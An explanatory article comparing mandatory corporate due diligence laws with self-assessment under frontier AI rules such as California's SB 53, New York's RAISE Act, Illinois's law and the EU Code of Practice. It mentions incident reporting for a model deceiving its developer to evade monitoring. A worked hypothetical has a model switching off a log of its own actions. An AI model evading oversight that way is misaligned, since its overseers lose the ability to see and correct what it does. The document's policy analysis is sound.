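# What mandatory corporate due diligence laws reveal about frontier AI self-assessment

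## What do corporate due diligence laws ask companies to do?

Corporate due diligence laws require large companies to look for harm to people, and often to the environment, in their own operations and those of their suppliers, and to address and report what they find. The earliest related laws date from 2010 and require little more than a report. France added a general duty to act in 2017, and Germany, Norway and the European Union followed. All of these laws rely on self-assessment, meaning that a company judges for itself what risks it creates and whether it meets its duties. Under recent rules for the most capable AI models, the developer similarly assesses the dangers of its own model and publishes how it intends to limit them. The due diligence laws are older, so they have a record to examine.

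Governments rely on self-assessment mostly for practical reasons. A clothing brand may buy from hundreds of factories in a dozen countries. A labour inspector from Paris has no authority in any of them and usually doesn't know which factories they are. The brand knows, or can find out, because it signs the contracts and sends its own staff to inspect the goods. So a government that wants to reduce the forced labour used to make goods sold in its shops requires the brand to investigate. The drawback is that regulators and outsiders normally learn about a company's due diligence only from what that company discloses, according to *Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure*, a 2025 comparison of the French, German and Norwegian laws.

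### The due diligence cycle

The term "due diligence" comes from business deals, in which a buyer investigates a company's finances before a merger. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, use the term for investigating danger to workers, neighbours and customers, whether or not it threatens the company's profits.

The Principles are deliberately non-binding. Bright, Duarte and Pacheco, in *Human Rights Due Diligence* (2024), describe two earlier UN attempts that failed. States never adopted a code of conduct for multinationals, and a set of demanding "Norms" did not win approval after 2003. John Ruggie, the professor who drafted the Principles, expected a treaty to be slow and hard to enforce, so he chose a voluntary standard that national laws could make binding later.

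Principles 17 to 21 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights describe a cycle of four steps: identify harm, act to prevent or reduce it, track the results, and communicate them. Principle 22 adds remedy for people the company has already harmed.

A company buying from a garment factory starts by finding out who could get hurt there, before the first order and again whenever conditions change. It should ask the workers or, where it can't, independent experts and local campaigners. It might learn that the factory locks a fire exit during shifts and that the sewing staff work unpaid overtime before each delivery. If it can't fix both at once, it should start with the fire exit, because the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies to address the most severe harm first, judged by how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone.

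What the company must do next depends on its own part in the harm. If it changes its orders a week before shipping, at a price that leaves nothing for overtime pay, it contributes to the harm and has to stop. It should also use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the factory's conduct, to reduce any harm that remains. If its only connection is that it buys the shirts, the right response is less clear-cut and depends on how much leverage it has, how badly it needs this supplier, how serious the abuse is and whether walking away would leave the workers worse off. A small buyer can gain leverage by joining with other customers of the same factory. If nothing works, the company should consider leaving.

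The company then checks whether the exit stays open and the wages are paid, using figures and the workers' own reports. The information it publishes should be "sufficient to evaluate the adequacy" of its response, which is a demanding test for a corporate report. Third-party verification, an outside check of the company's claims, appears only in the commentary, as something that can make a report more credible. If the company caused or contributed to the unpaid overtime, it should help put that right, for instance through back pay. A company that only bought the shirts has no such responsibility, though it may choose to help.

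Many companies endorsed the Principles, but fewer acted on them. Bright and colleagues cite a 2022 benchmark of 127 food, electronics and car companies in which over a third scored zero on human rights due diligence. Such results strengthened the case for legislation.

### Three legal designs

A disclosure law requires a company to report what it does about a risk, but not to do anything else. The UK Modern Slavery Act is the clearest case, because a company can comply by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps against slavery. California's act similarly requires a retailer to disclose how far it audits its suppliers or trains its buyers, but allows it to report that it does neither. Australia's act requires more of the statement, which must describe the company's risks, its actions and how it judges whether those actions work.

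Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act is a disclosure law, but companies have to investigate before they can write the reports it requires. It does not forbid anyone to buy the four minerals it covers (tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold), whose sale has funded armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that needs them for its products must ask where they came from. If they appear to have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must describe how it traced them, and the statute calls for an independent audit of that description.

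A due diligence law requires a company to identify, prevent and address harm, and usually to report on its efforts. Germany and Norway each assign a regulator to oversee their law. The German act requires a risk analysis at least once a year, covering the company's own operations and its direct suppliers. For indirect suppliers, the duty begins only when the company has "substantiated knowledge" of abuse, so a company that buys shirts from a factory can leave the cotton farm out of its analysis until it has evidence of abuse there. Companies report through a long online questionnaire from BAFA, the federal export control office, which can also investigate complaints and impose fines. The act creates no new right to sue for damages.

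Norway's Transparency Act applies to much smaller companies and does not specify the report's format. It requires companies to report actual harm as well as risks, a distinction that is less clear in the French law. It also gives any member of the public the right to ask a company how it handles a particular problem. The Consumer Authority supervises compliance.

France's 2017 law requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a vigilance plan that maps and ranks their risks, sets out how they assess subsidiaries and suppliers, and describes their preventive measures, alert system and monitoring. No regulator oversees the law, but a court can order a company to write a plan or improve an inadequate one. The law also creates civil liability, so people harmed by a breach can sue for compensation if they can show that compliance would have prevented the harm. French courts have only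 begun to interpret that requirement. Chambers and Vastardis (2021), in *Human Rights Disclosure and Due Diligence Laws*, point out that this arrangement leaves most of the oversight to civil society, and they argue for a larger role for the state.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 combined the two approaches, providing for both a regulator in every member state and civil liability. The EU cut the directive back in 2026, before any company had to comply.

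| Law | Who must comply | What the company owes | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act (2010) | Retailers and manufacturers active in the state, with worldwide receipts above $100 million | Online disclosure of efforts against forced labour and trafficking | State attorney general |
| US Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 (2010) | Companies that report to the US securities regulator and need any of the four minerals | Yearly report on the minerals' origin and, where relevant, on tracing them | Securities regulator |
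| UK Modern Slavery Act (2015) | Businesses with turnover of at least £36 million | Yearly statement of steps taken, or that there were none | Government minister, through the courts |
| Australia's Modern Slavery Act (2018) | Organisations with revenue of at least A$100 million | Yearly statement on risks, actions and their effectiveness | Government minister, who can name offenders |
| Norway's Transparency Act (in force 2022) | Companies that meet two of three tests: 50 full-time staff, turnover of NOK 70 million, balance sheet of NOK 35 million | Due diligence, a public account of it, answers to requests for information | Consumer Authority, with penalties |
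| Germany's Supply Chain Act (in force 2023) | Companies with at least 3,000 employees, lowered to 1,000 in 2024 | Yearly risk analysis, prevention, complaints procedure, report | BAFA, with fines |
| France's duty of vigilance law (2017) | Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, two years running | A vigilance plan, published and carried out | Courts, through orders and damages |
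| EU directive (2024 version) | EU companies with over 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, plus large foreign ones | Due diligence across operations, subsidiaries and business partners | National regulators and courts |

Even the stricter laws in the table impose only an obligation of means, which is a duty to take reasonable measures rather than to guarantee a result. A company does not break the French or German law merely because a supplier abused someone, so disputes are about whether the company's measures were reasonable. The Principles advise consultation, but Modern Slavery PEC's *Effectiveness of mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence* (2024), a British policy briefing, notes that legislators drafted most of these laws without meaningful input from the people the laws are supposed to protect.

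### Why lawmakers delegate the planning

Regulators faced the same problem in food safety and chemical plants well before they faced it in supply chains. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by the stage at which the state intervenes. The state can prescribe the equipment or method a firm must use, or it can set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm choose the method. Under management-based regulation, the state instead requires the firm to study its own hazards and draw up a plan to control them.

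Prescribing a method works when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. Setting a result works when the state can measure results cheaply. When firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, neither works well, and the case for management-based regulation is strongest. Meat processing is one of their examples, because inspectors can't see or smell bacteria and some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back. Forced labour several tiers down a supply chain seems to meet both conditions at least as well.

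Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as an "elementary" form of the same approach if it is meant to make managers notice a problem and change course. In their analysis, the bigger choice is whether to enforce planning, carrying out the plan, or both. Their model has two stages. The firm first plans, at a cost of C, knowing only the expected value, E(M), of its gain or loss from carrying out the plan. It learns the actual value, M, after planning. The state can impose a penalty P1 on firms that don't plan and a penalty P2 on firms that plan but don't carry out the plan. A firm with a finished plan will therefore carry it out if M is greater than −P2.

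If E(M) exceeds C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts voluntarily. If planning does not look worth the cost but M would turn out positive, P1 is enough. Massachusetts relies on this idea in its toxic chemicals law, which requires factories to plan reductions but not to carry them out. If M is negative, the firm will shelve its plan unless P2 outweighs the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is also the hardest, because firms have too little reason either to plan or to act and the state has to enforce both.

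In these terms, a pure disclosure law sets P2 at zero. It can still change conduct if a company discovers that acting is in its own interest, or if investors, customers and campaigners read the report and apply the pressure that the law does not. German fines and French damages are attempts to raise P2.

That can discourage firms from looking for problems, as an example from Coglianese and Lazer shows. A firm has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million to itself, so studying the problem has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that it discovers a fix that helps only the public, and the regulator would make it spend $2 million on that fix, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not look. If the law forces it to look, it has a reason to leave the expensive discovery out of its plan. A regulator can counter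 this only by understanding the planning well enough to notice what is missing, but the state delegated the planning because it lacked that knowledge.

### How compliance can become symbolic

Delegation can fail even when no company deliberately omits a known hazard from its plan. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happens in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a 1992 article on American employers and civil rights law. According to the summary of the article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to decide what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. In Edelman's account, they were guided by lawyers, consultants and personnel managers, and by each other. Certain policies and job titles spread until everyone, eventually including judges, accepted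 them as compliance. The result is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts policies and procedures that look like compliance but does not change its conduct.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec is more suspicious of motives. American law reduces the liability of companies that can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argues that the outward signs of such a programme are "easily mimicked" and that a court struggles to distinguish a real one from an imitation after the event. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up an imitation and receive the same leniency. Honest firms must add expensive procedures they may not need so that they don't look negligent when something goes wrong. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but she objects to a legal test that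 doesn't allow courts to identify which ones are.

Her argument also applies to supply chains. "Reasonable" and "appropriate" measures are at least as open to interpretation as "discrimination", and the factory is much further from the courtroom. Deva (2023), in *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe*, warns that badly drafted laws could encourage cosmetic compliance or let a company escape liability for harm by showing that it followed the procedure. The Guiding Principles leave some room for such a defence. Their commentary says that due diligence should help a company show it took every reasonable step, but cautions companies not to assume that this alone will clear them of liability.

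## Which frontier AI rules rely on the developer's own assessment?

All of the main frontier AI rules do, to different degrees. California's law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted close copies, and most of the largest developers have signed an EU Code of Practice. Under each, the company tests its own model, decides how dangerous it is and chooses the safeguards. The rules differ in how much of its reasoning the company must show a public authority, and whether that authority can overrule the company.

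The case for delegating these decisions is much the same as Coglianese and Lazer's case for letting meat plants plan their own hygiene. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement its law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, adds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and therefore favours mandatory transparency as a starting point.

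### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024 and convened a working group, whose recommendations became SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis describes the new bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The total includes any later training the developer adds to an existing model. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause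 names only large developers.

A company's accounts show its revenue but usually not the computing power behind its models, so outsiders have to estimate that or take the developer's word. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models. The legislature also worried about too narrow a definition, accepting in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

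"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

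A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits these risks. The biggest developers already published such documents voluntarily. SB 53 lists ten matters that the framework has to describe:

- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk
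- the safeguards it applies when an assessment points to such a risk
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- when and how it updates the framework
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run)
- its response to critical safety incidents
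- the internal governance that makes sure staff follow all this
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight

Capability thresholds matter most. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires extra safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point where a model could guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk. The developer defines each threshold, picks the tests and decides whether the model has reached it. If it has, the developer must do whatever it committed to in its framework, which could range from holding another meeting to withholding the model.

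Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, P2, the penalty for not carrying out a plan, is above zero, but the company writes the plan. A developer that promises never to release a model above a certain threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate mitigations", which gives lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

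The attorney general might argue that a framework vague enough to permit anything doesn't comply with the act. It is unclear how well that argument would work, and Ziosi and colleagues include the required level of detail among the choices California makes as it implements the law. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but none of the duties that follow requires due care as such.

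Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval. They must review the frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The act does not require them to publish a change before it takes effect. A company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, and the justification it published would not have to be a good one.

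Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. Much of the report is routine information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. It can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years.

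Some of the risk comes before release, when a company's own staff are using the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot compare them with what the company publishes.

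Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights under SB 53 unless it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has the logs and is the first to judge whether the deception shows such a risk.

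Finally, the act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The exemption therefore doesn't cover an honest but careless claim that a model is safe, though it probably covers an honest claim based on a defensible reading of weak tests.

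Supporters and critics disagree about how much of this the state can check. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. On the text alone, the critics have the stronger case. SB 53 gives the state summaries and incident reports, and it protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation. It does not give the state power to inspect a model, and it does not require developers to hand over the full assessment.

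### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to bring it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same coverage thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53.

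The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mostly by giving the state a little more say. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that it occurred, so they cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office.

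Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In its briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law as built on the "same core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but these go to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. They must also file ownership statements from 1 January 2027 and renew them yearly. The framework duty begins on 1 January 2028.

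The largest change in Illinois is requiring developers to have their compliance independently audited every year from 2028. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "self-described policy commitment".

There is no federal equivalent yet. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 to set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. That month a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated a draft bill that would make the three-state approach national, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also describes signs, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts,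 that a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. (High-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, come under separate rules.) The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of a model that meets this threshold must notify the European Commission. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether it is.

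The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is one way to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing doesn't prove compliance. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

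Signatories write a framework much as developers do under California's SB 53, but the Code specifies more of its contents. Each signatory must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Unlike SB 53, the Code bars a signatory from going ahead with a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must take measures such as restricting the model or withholding it. The signatory still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

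The bigger difference is what the authority sees. A signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model. The public may see less than in California, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

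### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly revenue starts work on a new model, and only SB 53 applies. Before and just after release, the company makes at least ten decisions about itself.

1. It decides whether the law covers the model. It plans 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 3 × 10^25 for later training, which makes 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. With 1 × 10^25 for the later training, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 and the model would have fallen outside the law.
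2. It decides what counts as dangerous. Its framework sets the biology threshold at "substantial" help to a novice.
3. It chooses the test. Sixty volunteers without laboratory training plan a difficult procedure, half of them with the model and half with a search engine.
4. It interprets the result. The volunteers with the model make 40% fewer serious mistakes. The company concludes that this is not "substantial", since most of their plans would still have failed, and that the model is below the threshold.
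5. It decides whether its engineers can use the model before release, assesses the risk of that and sends the state a summary.
6. It decides whether a strange event is reportable. During internal use the model switches off a log of its own actions. If this was deception that materially raised catastrophic risk, the company has 15 days to report it. The engineers decide that the model was trying to free up disk space.
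7. It decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release, and whether to ask an outside evaluator first.
8. It decides what to publish. The system card has a paragraph on the biology trial, and the company redacts the details of the procedure for public safety.
9. Two months after release, it improves the model's scientific reasoning and decides whether this is a "substantial" modification. Its framework contains the criteria. If the answer is no, it owes no new report.
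10. It decides whether to keep the threshold. It now thinks "substantial" was too cautious a word, so it changes the framework and publishes its reasons.

Nobody outside the company has to agree with any of these decisions before the model goes on sale, and several leave little for an outsider to examine, though the company may well be right every time. The fourth decision is the most important. If the system card states that the model is below the biology threshold, the statement is lawful as long as the company believed it and had reasonable grounds. An official who wanted to dispute it would need the trial data, which SB 53 does not require the company to submit.

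### Counterparts in due diligence law

Most of these duties resemble something in the older laws.

| Frontier AI rules | Closest due diligence counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | France's vigilance plan | A French court can order a company to improve an inadequate plan |
| Capability thresholds | Ranking of harms by severity | The UN Guiding Principles define severity; SB 53 leaves the measure to the developer |
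| Transparency report | Yearly modern slavery statement | One report for each new model, whatever the time of year |
| Summary of risk from internal use | German companies' reports to BAFA | The American summaries are confidential |
| Critical safety incident report | Norwegian companies' account of actual harm | Due within days, but for a much narrower set of events |
| Anonymous reporting channel for staff (California and Illinois) | French alert system, German complaints procedure | Only for employees who work on the risks |
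| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Independent audit under section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act | Covers compliance with the developer's duties, not one description in a report |

SB 53 and its two successors fall between a disclosure law and a due diligence law. They require a large developer to have a framework and follow it, whereas the UK Modern Slavery Act lets a company report that it has done nothing. The French and German laws are stricter, because they require reasonable or appropriate measures by a standard that the company doesn't set. The EU's rules come closer to a due diligence law, since the AI Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

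Two parts of the due diligence cycle have no real counterpart in the state laws. The Guiding Principles expect a company to consult the people it might harm, but a frontier developer only has to give the public a way to contact it. The Guiding Principles also expect a company to help remedy the harm it causes. The state laws leave existing rights to compensation unchanged, but the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no new right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties.

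## What did companies write in the reports the laws required?

Companies mostly described their policies. Researchers who studied the reports, sometimes using computers to analyze thousands at a time, found plenty about codes of conduct, staff training and committees, but much less about particular risks, cases of abuse or results. Many companies left out something the law required, and some published nothing. More companies seem to include an item when the law specifically asks for it, but often in vague terms.

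### Did companies report at all?

The UK Modern Slavery Act requires so little that it is a good test of basic compliance. Nersessian and Pachamanova (2022), in *Human Trafficking in the Global Supply Chain*, cite a 2019 independent review that found about 40% of covered companies were not complying at all. They think most of these companies did not know about the duty. Such ignorance is less plausible for companies on the London Stock Exchange. Young and Gad (2022), in *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, looked for the latest statements from 100 of them six years after the act passed, and 12 had none.

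The government opened a central registry in 2021, but filing there is voluntary. The Independent reported that the registry received 8,074 statements in 2022, down from 15,019 the year before. The procurement institute CIPS calculated that only 29% of the organisations required to write a statement had filed one there. Some of the rest probably published statements on their own websites, where outsiders have to look for them one by one.

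The act's one firm rule about content is that the board must approve the statement. Nersessian and Pachamanova ran text-analysis software over more than 17,000 statements from 2016 to 2019 and found that 38% never mentioned the board or its chair. They count these as breaches. But the software counted words, so the 38% might include statements that the board approved but that carry only the signature of "a director". Young and Gad, whose analysts read each statement, found a board member's signature on 92%. Their sample was later and included only listed companies, so both figures could be right if smaller firms follow the formalities less often.

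Australia's act sets mandatory criteria for what the reports must cover. In *Broken Promises*, Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues (2022) followed companies that buy from four industries with known labour abuses: clothing from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, fruit and vegetables from Australia, and seafood from Thailand. In the first year, 77% of 102 companies failed to address at least one of the criteria. In the second year, 66% of 95 companies did. Up to seven of the original 102 had probably failed to file a second report.

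ACSI's *Moving from paper to practice* (2021), a study for a group of Australian pension investors, had more favorable results. It found that most of the country's 200 largest listed companies met the minimum requirements. Dinshaw and colleagues included many private and mid-sized firms, which may explain part of the difference. The rest may be due to how strictly each team assessed the reports, such as whether they accepted a single sentence on how a company judges its measures as enough to meet the requirement.

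Marks have since gone up. The average for the largest 200 companies rose eight percentage points between 2021 and 2023, but only to 44%, according to ACSI's *Compliance without ambition* (2023). The Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Monash's report on modern slavery statements shows improvements* describes a steeper rise among the top 100, with over half receiving an A for 2024, compared with 3% for 2020. In a Medianet release (2025), the commissioner welcomed this progress but pointed to non-reporting and superficial statements among the many other companies the act covers. Even the top 100's grades are hard to interpret, because a company that knows the marking scheme can raise its grade by improving its drafting.

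### How specific were the statements?

Young and Gad scored 90 aspects of each British company's reporting and counted only full disclosure as a pass. Nearly half the companies (46%) described their slavery policies informatively, but only 28% gave an action plan based on the risks they had identified. About a quarter gave results against their own performance indicators, and 12% confirmed that they had used those results to make a decision. Longer statements were not necessarily better, because the longest often contained boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any company's report.

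General scores like these depend on a reader's idea of quality. Dinshaw and colleagues tested statements more precisely by choosing companies that bought from industries with well-documented abuses, so they knew at least one risk that each statement ought to mention. In the second year, 43% of companies still left it out. Among those that bought clothing from China, 72% did not mention the forced labour of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority whose treatment there had been international news for years. Companies that bought seafood did slightly worse than in the first year.

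In *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement*, Gad and Young (2026) assessed statements from the largest companies on the London exchange. The average score was almost 90% for describing policies and governance but 37% for evidence that anything came of them. Technology companies averaged 22% on that second measure, and makers and sellers of everyday consumer goods, which investors watch more closely, averaged 59%. Gad and Young call the difference between the policy and results scores a "say-do gap", which is misleading because both scores are based on what companies write in the same document. They also say that companies often do more than their statements show.

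Another sign of boilerplate would be text that stays the same from year to year. None of these studies measures that overlap directly. Dinshaw and colleagues report that some companies largely "rolled over" their first statement into the second, but they don't say how many. They did find that 56% of the improvements companies had promised for the following year remained unfulfilled in the next statement. This figure is arguably more useful than a count of repeated words because it also reflects companies that rewrote their statements without doing anything new, but it doesn't separate broken promises from those that companies kept and forgot to mention.

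American conflict minerals reports show how standard wording spreads. The securities regulator did not prescribe a format, so before the first deadline, law firms, trade associations and company lawyers circulated outlines and sample reports. This made the filings cheaper to write and more alike, according to the National Law Review. Edelman described a similar process among American employers, in which advisers and peers settle what compliance looks like. Davis Polk's *The Latest in Conflict Mineral Reporting* summarises an analysis by the accounting firm EY, which found little change in the second year. The average report grew from 4.8 to 6.4 pages, but the additional text described the company's due diligence process.

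A common format makes reports easier to compare, but someone still has to separate the standard text from the substance, and few public bodies have the staff to read thousands of statements a year. To help with this, researchers at the Mila institute in Quebec created *AIMS.au* (2025), a set of 5,731 Australian statements with labels on individual sentences, for training and testing language models. They describe telling concrete measures from vague claims as still challenging for such models. The way companies write is part of the difficulty.

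### French vigilance plans

French legislators tried to prevent box-ticking by leaving the content of the vigilance plan open. Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance?* explains that they wanted to give companies flexibility, and that the government has never issued a decree with more detail. The law does require each company to map and rank its risks.

Sia Partners' *Vigilance Plan Benchmark* (2023) examined the plans of 22 large companies, including Total, L'Oréal and Carrefour. Only two had a risk map that met the law's requirements, while 68% of the plans fell well short and a few others were partly complete. Nine plans only listed risks. A list of child labour, water pollution and discrimination would suit almost any multinational. A ranking is harder to copy because the company has to judge which risks are worst in its own business and where they occur. Sia Partners did not interview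 the companies, and it cautions that an incomplete plan doesn't prove that a company's actual measures break the law.

A more recent review found little change. FIR (2026), the French forum for responsible investment, assessed the plans for 2024 from companies in the CAC 40 stock index. All but two companies had published one, and the law doesn't apply to those two because they have too few employees in France. The plans were easier to read than before, and some gave more detail on how the company scores its risks. Most kept their old structure, and a few had lost material or become shorter. The jury for FIR's annual prize considered rewarding the most improved plan but decided against it because the progress was too slight. Some companies may have been busy with new EU sustainability reports, which were first due that year.

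Companies still wrote generic plans when they were free to decide the content. A detailed decree might not have prevented this either, because companies can fill in a detailed form with generic answers.

### "We could not determine the origin"

The reporting requirement in Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act is much narrower than the French law's. Companies must report where the minerals in their products came from, and most said they didn't know.

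Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every report from the first two years, about 1,300 a year. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, *Conflict minerals and firms’ ignorance over their supply chains*, 77% of companies in 2014 and 79% in 2015 could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 1% could confidently certify their products as free of conflict minerals. Companies with more suppliers, or with subsidiaries in more countries, found it harder. Kim and Davis concluded that the companies, which were three or more steps away from the mine, could not get reliable information and were not hiding anything.

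*Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found strong due diligence measures in only about 7% of the 2014 reports. Kim and Davis found that companies that spent more on due diligence were not significantly more likely to verify their supply chains.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since tracked the filings through random samples. The share of companies that reached some conclusion in the first stage, a preliminary inquiry into the country of origin, rose from an estimated 30% in 2014 to 63% in 2023. But GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of companies that carried out the fuller investigation that usually follows could not confirm the source in 2015. *Conflict Minerals* (GAO, 2024) put the share unable to determine the origin in 2023 at 62%, with a margin of error of up to ten points, so the share may not have changed.

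None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample labelled its products "DRC conflict free", though some may have qualified. Under 2014 guidance from the securities regulator's staff, a company needs an independent audit only if it uses that label. A company whose products qualified could therefore avoid paying for an audit by not using the label. The 1% in Kim and Davis's study may be too low for the same reason.

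Intel's 2016 filing was less flattering than its advertising and probably more useful to a careful reader. The company publicly committed to using only conflict-free minerals, and a campaign group praised it for a conflict-free product line. In the filing, however, Intel said it could not describe some of its processors and hard drives as conflict free under the law, according to The Journalist's Resource.

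### Five laws compared

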